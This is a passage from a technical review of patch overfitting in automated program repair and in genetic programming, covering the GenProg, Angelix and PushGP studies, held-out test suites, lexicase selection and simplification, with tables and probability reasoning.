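The 2015 results came from one collection of C programs, two of which had badly broken checks, so flaws in the collection could plausibly have explained the results. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (Martinez, Xuan and colleagues, 2018) tested that possibility on Java programs with a more modern testing framework. It used 224 bugs from four projects in Defects4J, a public dataset of real bugs in open-source Java projects. The four projects had some 12,000 tests between them.

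The researchers ran three tools they had built themselves. jGenProg and jKali are Java versions of GenProg and Kali. Nopol repairs only conditions. It changes an existing `if` or adds a new one before a statement, and uses a constraint solver to construct the condition. Each attempt had a three-hour limit, and the researchers kept the first patch that passed the tests. The tools produced 84 patches for 47 bugs. One researcher studied each patch and then presented a verdict to a colleague in a live session. If doubt or disagreement remained, they recorded "unknown".

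| | Patches | Correct | Incorrect | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| All | 84 | 11 | 61 | 12 |

The correct patches fix nine bugs. Even if all 12 undecided patches were correct, the share of correct patches would be only 27%, so the uncertainty doesn't change the main finding. Qi and colleagues cite a preliminary version, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), as finding 8 of 42 patches undoubtedly correct, which is also a low share. The researchers were judging their own tools, which makes their 61 negative verdicts more believable.

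A bug in the Commons Math library shows how the Java patches went wrong. A method that should return an array of random samples crashed when it tried to store a sample of the wrong type. The developers fixed this by changing the type of the array. jKali deleted the line that stores the samples, so the method returned an array of empty entries. This passed the test, which checked only that the array had length one. Martinez and colleagues list 21 bugs of this kind, where they blame the tests more than the tools. Where the tests were stricter, some patches fitted the test data, for example by working only for matrices of the size in the failing test.

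Recognising a correct patch can take more work than spotting a bad one. Nopol repaired a stopwatch class in which stopping a suspended timer overwrote the saved stop time. The developers' fix checks whether the timer is running. Nopol's patch checks whether the stop time is less than a constant equal to 1. This works because the stop time is −1 while the timer runs and a count of milliseconds once it is suspended. A reader who didn't trace those values would probably reject the patch as nonsense.

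Martinez and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it was identical or equivalent to the developers' fix, and assumed that every such fix was right. No second person judged the patches independently, so they could not measure agreement between inspectors. They list subjectivity, weak tests and problems in the original experiment as possible reasons why GenProg's count of fixed defects fell from 55 to 2. Subjectivity is unlikely to explain most of that fall, because 37 of the 55 defects had no patch that gave the right outputs on the existing tests.

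They also judge GenProg more favorably than Qi and colleagues do. jGenProg correctly fixed four bugs that neither of the other tools could, including one where it supplied a missing argument by copying a call from elsewhere in the same class. They conclude that GenProg's basic idea is sound and belongs in a combined tool. They add that neither benchmark reflects the mix of bugs found in practice, so neither 2 in 105 nor 9 in 224 is a general rate of successful repair.

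Inspecting the 84 patches took the researchers more than ten full days, and a single patch could take several hours. They left 12 undecided, mostly because they lacked the specialist knowledge to say what the program should have done.

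## Repair experiments scored on tests the tool had not seen

Smith and colleagues avoided manual inspection by evaluating patches on held-out tests. This requires programs with two good, independent test suites, one to guide the repair and one to evaluate the resulting patch. Real projects rarely have both, so Smith and colleagues used student homework.

### Two suites for each assignment

Their benchmark, IntroClass, comes from an introductory C course at UC Davis with about 200 students. Each student wrote six small programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers and one that counts the syllables in a word. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and the grading system reported only how many tests they had passed. The benchmark contains 998 submissions that passed at least one test in a suite and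 failed at least one other.

The instructor wrote one suite from the requirements, dividing the possible inputs into classes and testing one input from each, which gave six to nine tests per assignment. The other suite comes from KLEE, a tool that runs a program with unknowns in place of its inputs, records the conditions for reaching each branch, and solves them to find inputs that reach it. KLEE's tests, with a few the researchers added by hand, cover every branch of the instructor's solution. They may not cover every branch of a student's program, which can be organised quite differently.

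Of the 998 programs, 778 failed at least one of the instructor's tests. For each of these, Smith and colleagues drew training suites containing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructor's tests, and kept the ratio of passing to failing tests the same. They ran each tool 20 times on each suite with different random seeds:

778 programs × 4 suites × 20 runs = 62,240 attempts per tool

The tools were GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, a random-search tool also known as RSRepair. GenProg found a patch that passed its training tests in 25.9% of attempts and patched 466 programs at least once. TrpAutoRepair succeeded in 31.1% of attempts and patched 444 programs.

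GenProg alone thus produced 16,104 patches, far too many for anyone to read. The design also lets researchers change one factor at a time and measure the effect, which is impossible with an archive of old patches. In 2025 researchers used the design again to test language models.

### How the patches scored

The median patch passed 75% of the KLEE tests for both GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, and the means were 68.7% and 72.1%, respectively. AE did somewhat worse, with a median of 50% and a mean of 64.2%. At least half of the GenProg and TrpAutoRepair patches overfit, since half of them scored 75% or less.

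These scores are easy to overrate. KLEE chooses inputs to reach different branches, so a patch that passes 75% of KLEE's tests may be right on far more or far less than 75% of all inputs. The unpatched program also passed some of the held-out tests, so the change in score after repair is more informative than the final score.

TrpAutoRepair's patches did worse on held-out tests as the original program got better, and when a program already passed most of its training tests, the patch usually broke more held-out tests than it fixed. GenProg's trend line rises slightly, but it is below zero for programs that passed fewer than 75% of their training tests and barely above zero for the rest. This contradicts Smith and colleagues' conclusion that both tools do more good than harm to poor programs. The result for good programs matters more in practice, because software already in use normally passes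 nearly all its tests.

Both tools produced worse patches when given smaller training suites. The trend is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but weak, so suite size explains only a little of the variation in patch quality.

The source of the tests had a much larger effect. When Smith and colleagues used KLEE's tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to judge it, instead of the reverse, the scores fell sharply for both tools. They conclude that human-written tests guide repair better. This is plausible, but the swap also changed which tests judged the patches, and the instructor's tests may be harder to pass by accident.

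Two possible remedies did little. Patches scored about the same with and without GenProg's clean-up step, which shortens a finished patch. The researchers also tried running at least three patches for the same bug and taking the most common output. This helped only TrpAutoRepair patches trained on KLEE's tests, and the improvement was negligible.

Smith and colleagues treated each student's final submission as a human patch and found that students overfitted too, with many submissions failing some of the KLEE tests. The paper's text gives students a higher average than either tool, while a figure caption gives GenProg the highest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The expected outputs for KLEE's tests presumably came from the instructor's solution, so where the assignment was unclear, passing meant matching that solution. Some of the students' and tools' failures may therefore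 reflect reasonable readings of an unclear requirement.

### A wrong patch and a right one from the same tests

Smith and colleagues illustrate overfitting with one student's function for the median of three numbers. With the variables renamed, it works like this:

```
if a == b, or a == c, or a is strictly between b and c: return a
if b == c, or b is strictly between a and c: return b
if a < c < b: return c
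```

The last line handles only one of the two orders in which c is the median. If b < c < a, the function ends without returning an answer. It fails one of KLEE's six tests and one of the instructor's seven.

GenProg repaired this function using the KLEE tests, and the result was evaluated on the instructor's tests. One run produced patch A, which weakens the first condition and then adds a line that returns c if b < a. Another run, with the same tests but a different random seed, produced patch B, which returns c whenever none of the three conditions holds.

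| Input (a, b, c) | Suite | Right answer | Student's function | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | KLEE | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| (8, 2, 6) | Instructor | 6 | none | 6 | 6 |
| (6, 2, 8) | Instructor | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| (8, 6, 2) | Instructor | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Among KLEE's six inputs, only (2, 0, 1) has b smaller than a, and for that input c is the median. Patch A therefore passes all six tests. It fixes the result for one ordering of the three numbers but breaks two orderings that the student's code handled correctly, so the function now passes five of the instructor's tests instead of six.

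Smith and colleagues describe both patches as overfitting. They call patch B reasonable but say that the equality checks it keeps from the student's code are incorrect. The checks are correct, because if two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. Patch B gives the right answer on every input, as does the student's later rewrite. Careful readers misjudged a patch to a function of about ten lines, which is a good argument for judging patches by running them. The example also shows that weak tests leave the outcome to chance, since only the random seed determined whether GenProg found the wrong patch or the right one.

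### Repair by solving constraints

GenProg and TrpAutoRepair edit a program and test the result. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment on tools that use logic to work out a patch. They mainly studied Angelix.

1. Pick a suspicious expression, such as the condition of an `if`, and replace it with an unknown.
2. Run a few training tests (two at first) and work out which values of the unknown would make them pass.
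3. Construct an expression that takes those values, as close to the original expression as possible.
4. Run the whole training suite. If a test fails, add it to the tests used in step 2 and continue the search.

Le and colleagues also tried two other solvers in step 3, CVC4 and Enumerative, and tested an older tool called SemFix. They used 225 distinct IntroClass programs and 651 programs from Codeflaws, a collection of bugs from online programming contests. Contestants can see three of the tests on average, and the organisers keep about 40 more for judging. They chose Codeflaws bugs that involve faulty comparisons and conditions, which suit these tools.

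A patch counts as overfitting here if it fails even one held-out test.

| | IntroClass: patches | Overfitting | Codeflaws: patches | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 81 | 61 (75%) | 81 | 44 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 71 | 57 (80%) | 91 | 76 (84%) |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 59 | 48 (81%) | 92 | 80 (87%) |
| SemFix | 99 | 86 (87%) | 56 | 38 (68%) |

Angelix produced an incorrect patch for another student's median program when it had too few tests. With a quarter of the instructor's tests, it derived its constraints from the single input (6, 2, 8), which requires two of the program's conditions to be false. The patch met that requirement but failed on (8, 2, 6). With half of the tests, Angelix also derived the constraint that one of those conditions must be true for (8, 2, 6), and its new patch passed every held-out test.

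Le and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the size of the training suite makes little difference to overfitting, and that constraint-based tools may be safer than GenProg when tests are scarce. Their IntroClass counts support the first conclusion for three of the four tools, but not for Angelix with its own solver. Its overfitting rate falls from 84% with a quarter of the tests to 81% with half, 79% with three quarters and 75% with all of them. (The paper's text gives 94% for half of the tests, which doesn't match its table.) On Codeflaws the rate falls from 88% to 54%. The results also differ from those of Smith and colleagues partly because the two studies measure overfitting differently. A patch that used to fail four held-out tests and now fails one has improved on the 2015 measure, but still counts as overfitting on the 2018 measure.

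Human-written tests were not better for every tool either. Angelix overfitted about equally often with KLEE's tests (73%) and the instructor's (75%), while the rates for CVC4 and Enumerative rose from about 80% with the instructor's tests to 95% with KLEE's. Generated tests can also be added during the search, as in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018), a study of the repair tool Nopol.

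The solvers often succeeded on different programs. CVC4 and Enumerative found patches that passed the held-out tests for some bugs where Angelix's own solver found none. Le and colleagues attribute one such case to how the solvers treat constants. CVC4 and Enumerative prefer variables to constants and found the correct condition, while Angelix's solver built one that didn't generalise. They suggest running several solvers and trusting a patch more when the solvers agree.

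### Checking patches against a specification

Unlike held-out tests, a formal specification defines which outputs are correct for every input. For a program that returns the smallest of four numbers, it would require the result to be one of the four and no greater than any of them. Software can then search for an input on which the patch violates the specification.

In *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025) translated each IntroClass patch into C#, added a specification, and gave the result to Pex. Pex explores the paths through a program and solves for inputs that break the specification. When it found such an input, they ran it on the original patched program to confirm the failure.

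| | Programs attempted | Programs patched | Programs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 570 | 127 | 30 |
| Angelix | 359 | 89 | 23 |
| Nopol | 297 | 32 | 6 |

A fourth tool, AutoFix, produced one patch, which was wrong. A patch counts as correct here if Pex found no violation, which does not prove that it is correct. Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues acknowledge that the check is incomplete in *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, an earlier version of the study, so the true numbers of correct patches may be even lower.

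These tools also had more tests to work with than in the earlier experiments. For every assignment, the number of tests Zemín and colleagues list equals the sum of the instructor's tests and KLEE's, so the tools seem to have trained on both suites. About three quarters of the patched programs were still wrong.

Zemín and colleagues then tested the held-out method directly, using the Angelix patches that Le and colleagues had published. Removing duplicates left 2,120 patches for three assignments. Of these, 422 passed the full IntroClass suite, but only 80 of the 422 also passed Pex. The held-out tests had accepted 342 wrong patches, or 81% of those that passed. Many were variants for the same program, so it is fairer to count by program. On that count, 61 student programs had a patch that passed the tests, and 16 had one that also passed Pex. It isn't clear which experiments the archived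 files came from, so these figures can't be used to correct any particular rate in the 2018 paper, but they do show that its overfitting rates are probably too low.

Zemín and colleagues also gave the tools much larger training suites, adding about 100 or 1,000 inputs per assignment. For the assignment to compute a median, the smaller addition was all 125 triples of numbers from −2 to 2. Qi and colleagues' reruns of GenProg could not settle whether better tests produce more correct patches when the tool can express them. For Angelix, they did. With about 100 extra tests, it patched 36 programs instead of 89, but 33 of those patches were correct, compared with 23 before. With about 1,000 extra tests, it ran out of time on 69 programs and produced only 16 correct patches. Nopol went from 32 patches to 8 and kept its six correct ones.

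GenProg's results with the larger suites are hard to believe. With about 100 extra tests, it patched 256 programs instead of 127, but the number of correct patches fell from 30 to 10. Zemín and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of GenProg's search, but a fault in the test scripts seems more likely. A patch that passes the larger suite also passes the smaller one, so extra tests should not make patches easier to find. GenProg also supposedly patched 67 median programs to pass all 125 triples, which include every possible order of three numbers, yet Pex rejected all 67. Every Angelix and Nopol patch that passed the same triples was correct.

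In *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods*, Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues (2021) reached a much more favourable figure, with about 59% of patches correct. They wrote Java programs with formal specifications, verified them, and made faulty variants with exactly one bug each. They then ran seven repair tools on the variants and used an automated verifier to judge the patches. They also warn that patches can change a program's complexity and cause numerical problems.

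### Why the rates differ

The share of wrong patches in these studies runs from about 41% to 87%. The programs being repaired probably matter more than how strictly the patches were checked. Stricter checking can't explain the range, because the lowest rate comes from one of the strictest checks. A verified program with one bug needs only a single change to be correct, and a good tool has a fair chance of finding that change or an equivalent one. A beginner's program may have several faults, some of which no training test reveals. A patch that fixes only the visible fault counts as wrong even if it breaks nothing, because the other faults remain.

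The overfitting rate also varies with the tool and how it uses the tests. On Codeflaws, 54% of Angelix's patches and 87% of Enumerative's overfitted the same training tests, though the two versions differ only in the solver. Angelix's rate on Codeflaws rose to 81% when Le and colleagues made it use all the training tests for its constraints from the start, because it then found many more patches and most of the new ones were wrong. On IntroClass, the same change lowered the rate slightly.

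Studies also measure success differently. Zemín and colleagues ran GenProg ten times per program and credited it with a correct patch if any run produced one. This is generous, since a user can't tell which of ten passing patches is correct. Smith and colleagues averaged test scores over patches, and the average can be 70% even if no patch is correct.

Later papers tend to leave out these distinctions. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) lists overfitting rates of 73–81% from Le and colleagues beside 92–98% from Qi and colleagues. The 73–81% range omits the 54% for Angelix on Codeflaws, and the 92–98% range appears to include patches that passed only because of the faulty test scripts. Qi and colleagues found that 89–95% of the plausible patches they examined were wrong, depending on the tool.

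### From homework to real software

Zemín and colleagues argue that small programs make their case stronger, because a tool that can't repair 30 lines is unlikely to do better on a large project. The 2015 inspection of patches for large C programs is consistent with this. But size has several effects. In a homework program, almost every test runs most of the code. A large project has many features that only one or two tests touch, which makes harmful deletions easier. However, a large project may also have thousands of regression tests, and it gives GenProg far more code to copy. When Smith and colleagues gave the tools extra code to draw on, neither the number of patches nor the amount of overfitting changed.

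They recommend that experiments on real software also hold back some tests, including tests that run the same code as the failing ones. They criticise a study from the same period for judging patches only on tests that never ran the faulty lines, because such tests miss the damage that a patch is most likely to do. However, holding back the relevant tests leaves the tool with fewer of them to guide the repair.

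Le and colleagues thought that generating independent test suites for large programs would take too many resources, so for nine bugs in real Java projects they checked whether patches were equivalent to the developers' fixes. At least one of their three solvers produced an equivalent patch for every bug. They had chosen bugs with short, clear fixes so that they could compare the patches by hand.

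## Genetic programming scored on cases kept out of evolution

The student programs in those repair experiments already partly worked. When genetic programming builds a program from scratch, the fitness cases are the only description of the task, and for years researchers often judged the finished program on those same cases. Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues criticized this practice in 2006 in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*. They excused it for early toy problems, which only had to show that the method could work. But machine learning had long since abandoned it, and papers on evolutionary computing were still appearing without held-out results.

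Their own experiments show how misleading the old practice could be. They evolved formulas to sort records from six public datasets into two classes, holding back a tenth of each dataset at a time. For radar signals, the average error was 4.1% on the records used in evolution and 10.5% on the held-out ones. For credit applications, the two figures were 22.7% and 29.3%.

A program that counts vowels or reverses a list should be right every time, so it calls for a stricter standard than a classifier, which may still be useful if it is wrong on a tenth of new records.

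### A benchmark with a separate test set

In *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, Helmuth and Spector (2015) present 29 beginners' programming problems, 23 from an online textbook and six from IntroClass, whose faulty student programs they left out. Most problems have 100 to 200 training cases and a test set about ten times as large. They count a run as successful only if it finds a program with zero error on both sets.

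The training and test cases come from the same sources, a mixture of hand-picked edge cases and randomly generated inputs. This is a less strict check than the two independent suites Smith and colleagues used for repair, because any kind of input that the generators never produce will be missing from both sets.

Helmuth and Spector ran PushGP on the suite. PushGP evolves programs in Push, a language designed so that instructions can appear in any order and still run. They made 100 runs per problem with each of three ways of choosing parents. The best, lexicase selection, solved 22 problems at least once, and tournament selection solved 13.

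They published only the number of successes on the test set and a few remarks on the failures. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) later gave the number of lexicase runs that had passed the training cases. Comparing the two sets of figures shows that the share of these runs that also passed the test set varies widely between problems.

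| Problem | Output | Runs that passed the training cases | Runs that also passed the test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Anagrams | true or false | 14 | 0 |
| Compare String Lengths | true or false | 60 | 7 |
| Small or Large | "small", "large" or nothing | 33 | 5 |
| Last Index of Zero | a position in a list | 78 | 21 |
| Median | one of the three inputs | 93 | 45 |
| Mirror Image | true or false | 97 | 78 |
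| Replace Space with Newline | text and a count | 54 | 51 |
| Count Odds | a count | 8 | 8 |

Judged on its training cases, PushGP would appear to solve Median almost every time and Compare String Lengths more than half the time. It would also appear to do badly on Count Odds, but all eight programs that passed the training cases for that problem also passed the test set.

The Small or Large problem shows why the test set needs to be big. The program must print "small" for numbers below 1,000 and "large" for numbers from 2,000 up, and the inputs run from −10,000 to 10,000. If an evolved program stops printing "small" at 1,050 instead of 1,000, it is wrong on 50 of about 20,000 inputs. A test set of 100 random cases would miss the mistake about 78% of the time, and a set of 1,000 would miss it about 8% of the time. A hand-picked case just above 1,000 would catch it.

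### Lexicase selection

Unlike tournament selection, lexicase selection never adds up a program's errors. To choose one parent, it works as follows.

1. Make every program in the population a candidate, and shuffle the training cases into a random order.
2. Take the first case and find the lowest error that any candidate has on it.
3. Discard every candidate with a higher error on that case.
4. If one candidate is left, it becomes the parent. If several are left but no cases remain, pick one of them at random.
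5. Otherwise, move to the next case and return to step 2.

The algorithm reshuffles the cases for every parent. Here is a small example with three programs and three cases.

| | Error on case 1 | Error on case 2 | Error on case 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program P | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Program Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Program R | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

A tournament among all three always picks Q, which has the lowest total error but solves no case exactly. Lexicase selection picks P when case 1 or 2 comes first and R when case 3 comes first, and it never picks Q. If P handles one part of the task and R handles another, their descendants may handle both. Tournaments rarely preserve such specialists. Helmuth calculates that programs with worse than median total error make up less than 0.8% of parents when tournaments have seven entrants.

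But a program can also be a specialist by luck, or because it contains a condition that happens to fit a few training cases. This matters most when outputs can take only a few values. If 1,000 programs answer true or false at random, each case in the shuffled order eliminates about half of them. After ten cases roughly one is left, and lexicase selection makes it a parent because it happened to be right on all ten. If the output were a number between 0 and 1,000, hardly any of these programs would get even one case exactly right.

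Random guessing has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of passing 100 true-or-false cases, but evolution can start from a simple answer and patch the exceptions. In Compare String Lengths, the program must determine whether three strings are in strictly increasing order of length. For strings of random length this is true about one time in six, so a program that always answers "false" is right on about five cases in six, though the benchmark's actual mix of cases may be less lopsided. Evolution can then add any condition that separates the "true" cases in the training set from the rest, whether or not it has much to do with length. Each answer is either right or wrong, with no partial credit, so the score doesn't help distinguish good conditions from bad ones.

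In grammar-guided genetic programming, which assembles programs from the rules of a language's grammar, lexicase selection also overfits most on problems with few possible outputs. On one such problem, it produced longer programs with more branches and loops than other selection methods did, which is consistent with the programs accumulating special cases.

The five problems in the 2015 experiment that scored each case only as right or wrong were all among the ten where the most programs failed to generalise. Helmuth and Spector suggest giving such problems more informative error measures. These had already helped the search on another problem, a text-formatting task called X-Word Lines. PushGP never solved it when the only measure was how far the printed text differed from the correct text, but it did after Helmuth and Spector added separate scores for line breaks and words per line.

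Lexicase selection still found more programs that passed the test set than tournament selection did, by 7 to 3 on Compare String Lengths and 45 to 7 on Median. It did significantly worse than another method only on Smallest, where programs must find the smallest of four numbers. It had 81 successes on that problem, against 98 for implicit fitness sharing, which gives extra credit for cases few other programs solve.

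### Changing the cases during the run

One way to discourage programs from fitting a fixed set of cases is to keep changing the set. Down-sampled lexicase selection chooses parents using only a random sample of the training cases, redrawn every generation. When a program passes the whole sample, the system runs it on the full training set, and the search stops only if the program passes that too. Sampling a quarter of the cases cuts the computation per generation to about a quarter, so the search can run for four times as many generations with the same total computation.

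Helmuth and Spector (2021), in *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection*, compared down-sampled and ordinary lexicase selection on 26 of the problems from 2015. When each sample contained a quarter of the training cases, down-sampled selection had significantly more successes on nine problems and significantly fewer on none.

To check whether less overfitting explained the gain, they calculated what share of the programs that passed the training set also passed the test set. The share did not differ significantly on any problem. It rose on three of the problems where programs generalised worst, from 49% to 61% for Compare String Lengths, from 57% to 69% for Median and from 32% to 42% for Small or Large, so a modest benefit on such problems remains possible. But it barely changed on Last Index of Zero and fell slightly on Digits, another problem where many programs fail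 to generalise.

The better explanation is that evaluating each program on fewer cases lets the search try more programs. Using the freed executions for larger populations worked about as well as using them for more generations. Helmuth and Spector also tested whether the benefit came from a changing environment, by selecting each parent on different cases while keeping the full training set in use every generation. On three problems this did about as well as down-sampling or better, though it used ten times as many program executions.

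A related method chooses the new cases deliberately. In *Generational Computation Reduction in Informal Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, Helmuth, Pantridge and colleagues (2024) start with an active set of ten random training cases. Whenever a program passes all the active cases, they run it on the rest of the training set. If it fails any, they add one of the failed cases, a counterexample, to the active set. Many runs never produced a program that passed the first ten cases, so they never gained any more. The researchers therefore also tried adding a case after every 50 generations without an addition, choosing one that the best program failed.

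The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that passed the held-out test set. All the methods had the same budget of program executions. The down-sampled runs used samples of about ten cases.

| Problem | All training cases | Ten fixed cases | New sample each generation | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, plus one after 50 generations without an addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare String Lengths | 32 | 0 | 25 | 13 | 20 |
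| Mirror Image | 100 | 13 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Double Letters | 19 | 4 | 72 | 24 | 32 |
| Syllables | 38 | 9 | 61 | 24 | 62 |
| X-Word Lines | 61 | 35 | 95 | 75 | 89 |
| Vector Average | 88 | 71 | 100 | 87 | 97 |

The column for ten fixed cases shows overfitting most clearly. Ten true-or-false cases have 1,024 possible sets of answers and the population has 1,000 programs, so a program can easily pass all ten by luck, which ends the run. Among problems with true-or-false answers, successes fall from 100 to 13 on Mirror Image and from 32 to none on Compare String Lengths. On Vector Average, where the answer is a decimal number, they fall only from 88 to 71. The drop on Double Letters probably has another cause. Its program must double every letter but triple every exclamation mark, and ten random strings may contain too few exclamation marks to establish the second rule.

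Across all 12 problems, using only counterexamples did significantly better than using all the training cases on one problem and significantly worse on four. The version with the regular additions did significantly better on five and worse on none. The two true-or-false problems collected the most counterexamples, because programs kept passing the active cases without solving the problem.

Both methods change how the search proceeds, but it still stops only when a program passes every case in the original training set, so it can still accept a program that overfits that set. Helmuth and colleagues report only successes, so their results don't show whether a program that passes is any more likely to be correct. They mention a prototype in which a person supplies the first few cases and then judges whether proposed new ones are counterexamples. This could add information that the original cases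 lack, but it takes someone's time.

### Counterexamples from a specification

The method came from a stricter version that uses a formal specification instead of a fixed training set. *Machine Learning and Formal Verification for Acquisition of Knowledge* (Błądek, 2022) describes this version in full. The search begins with no tests. When a program passes a large enough share of the tests collected so far, a solver tries to prove that it meets the specification on every input. If the proof succeeds, the search ends. If it fails, the solver supplies an input on which the program goes wrong, and this input becomes a new test. Similar loops outside genetic programming are called counterexample-guided synthesis.

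In this version, no program can be accepted just for fitting a finite list of cases. Inputs chosen by the solver also guided the search better than random ones. Submitting programs for proof once they passed 75% of the tests worked slightly better than using the other thresholds Błądek tried.

The evolutionary method solved fewer integer arithmetic problems than two exact synthesis tools, one of them the solver CVC4, and took much longer. It did better than both tools on the harder problems with text strings. Its programs were also often several times shorter.

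The drawbacks are that somebody has to write the specification and the solver has to be able to reason about the programs. Helmuth and colleagues point out that no procedure can decide, for every program in a language with unrestricted loops, whether it meets a specification. Most of the 2015 problems need loops or recursion. Verifiers can still succeed on particular programs with unrestricted loops, as they did in the repair experiments on Java and C#, but they aren't reliable enough for a search that produces thousands of odd candidates.

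### Simplifying the program afterwards

Evolved programs usually contain code that makes no difference to their results on the training cases. Researchers first wrote simplifiers to make such programs easier to read, then noticed that some programs that had failed the test set passed it after simplification.

Helmuth and colleagues measured the effect in a 2017 paper. Their procedure removes a few random pieces of the program and runs the rest on every training case. If every error is unchanged, it keeps the shorter program; otherwise it restores the pieces. It repeats this 10,000 times, which takes about as much computation as ten generations of evolution.

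They applied five variants of the procedure, 100 times each, to about 900 programs that had passed their training cases in the 2015 lexicase runs. Simplification raised the share of programs that passed the test set from 65% to 76%. About a third of the attempts on failing programs produced one that passed, while a little over 1% of the attempts on passing programs produced one that failed. The low rate of damage matters because a user without held-out cases doesn't know whether the program being simplified already generalizes.

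The gain varied by problem, reaching about 25 percentage points for Median. The averages depend heavily on a few easy problems that supplied around 100 programs each. The procedure made results worse on Double Letters, where one of the six programs was correct before simplification but most simplified versions of it were not, because the training cases didn't exercise every part it needed.

GenProg's clean-up step works on the same principle but made little difference in Smith and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that a patch contains only a few edits, most of which are needed to pass the tests, while a program evolved from scratch may be twice as long as necessary and contain many conditions that fit individual cases.

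### Do shorter programs generalise better?

Helmuth and colleagues think smaller programs generalize better, at least in PushGP. Among programs that had failed the test set, those that shrank to fewer than about 25 elements were much more likely to pass it afterwards than those that stayed large. In grammar-guided genetic programming, it also helps to continue a run after the first program passes the training cases, collect more that pass, and keep the smallest.

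The correlation pools programs for different problems, which weakens it as evidence. Harder problems may need longer programs and also be harder to get right, so length and failure could be correlated even if neither caused the other. The comparison of the five simplification variants avoids this confound because all five started from the same programs. The variant that produced the shortest programs on average ranked worst for generalisation. The differences in generalisation were too small to be significant, but they give no sign that removing the last few instructions helps.

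Gagné and colleagues combined two measures. During evolution, they preferred the smaller of two programs whenever their errors were equal. They also set aside a third of the training data as a validation set, which they used only to choose the final program. With both measures, the average program for classifying breast tumours shrank from 83 elements to fewer than seven, and its error on held-out records went from 3.4% to 3.3%. For radar signals, the average held-out error rose slightly, from 10.5% to 11.0%. Across the datasets, the programs became much smaller and about equally accurate. Gagné and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a bias towards simple programs sometimes increased the error on new data.

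These results are consistent if the benefit of simplification depends on which code the simplifier removes. Deleting a condition that exists only to satisfy three training cases should help on new inputs, and deleting code that never runs should make no difference. Deleting a branch that the training cases did not reach makes the program worse. Simplification is therefore worth trying on a program evolved from scratch, but length is a poor guide when the easiest way to shorten a program is to leave out part of the task, as it was for many of GenProg's patches.

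### The benchmark after ten years

In *PSB2* (2021), Helmuth and Peter Kelly reported that more than 80 papers had used the 2015 problems, and they introduced 25 harder ones. Down-sampled lexicase selection solved 17 of the new problems at least once in 100 runs, and ordinary lexicase selection solved 13.

In a 2026 retrospective in the SIGEVO newsletter (*Volume 19, Issue 1*), Helmuth and Spector count 26 of the 29 original problems as solved, up from 22. This count is generous because a problem needs only one successful run to qualify. In the 2021 experiments, for example, ordinary lexicase selection solved Checksum once in 100 runs, and by then the problem had 300 training cases instead of the original 100. Success rates for many problems have also improved a great deal, but Helmuth and Spector concede that genetic programming still struggles with larger programs.

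Helmuth and Spector suggest that, even now that language models write so much code, genetic programming may suit tasks that are easier to specify by examples than in words. They also suggest that the two approaches might work well together, but they report no results for a combination. A written description could help with overfitting in particular. If no training case for Double Letters contains an exclamation mark, a search given only inputs and outputs cannot recover the rule "triple every exclamation mark", but a written description can state it.

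## What theory says about passing a finite set of tests

In any language with an `if`, a finite test suite can't rule out every wrong program unless it covers every input. If the suite leaves out an input, it is easy to write a wrong program that checks for that input, returns a wrong answer there, and otherwise runs the correct program. This program passes every test.

An enormous number of wrong programs can pass a finite set of tests. A function that takes one byte and returns true or false has 256 possible inputs. If a test suite tests 100 of them, the function could return either value for each of the other 156, so 2¹⁵⁶ different behaviours pass and only one of them is correct.

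Yet search tools sometimes return correct programs. Whether they do depends on which programs that pass the tests they can produce, and which of these they find first.

### The first patch that passes

Suppose a repair tool can produce c correct patches and k wrong ones that pass the tests. It tries candidates in random order and stops at the first plausible patch. Candidates that fail the tests don't affect the result, because the tool discards them and moves on. Each plausible patch is equally likely to come first, so

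P(first plausible patch is correct) = c / (c + k)

Suppose 2 correct patches and 200 wrong ones pass the tests, and a repair tool returns one of them at random. The probability that it returns a correct patch is 2/202, or about 1%. If better tests eliminate 180 of the wrong patches, the probability rises to 2/22, which is still only about 9%.

The improvement is worth more to a developer who is willing to read several patches. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, give the chance of finding at least one correct patch among n randomly chosen ones, when K of the N patches are correct:

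1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. For n = 1 the formula reduces to K/N, which equals c/(c + k). A developer who reads ten of the 202 patches has about a 10% chance of seeing a correct one. A developer who reads ten of the remaining 22 has a 71% chance. Real lists are usually shorter. In an experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, the median was two distinct patches per tool and bug.

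Adding a valid test can't lower the share of passing patches that are correct, because a valid test never removes a correct patch. But if the search space contains no correct patches, better tests can't raise that share above zero. A lack of correct patches probably explains why GenProg stopped finding patches when Qi and colleagues strengthened its tests.

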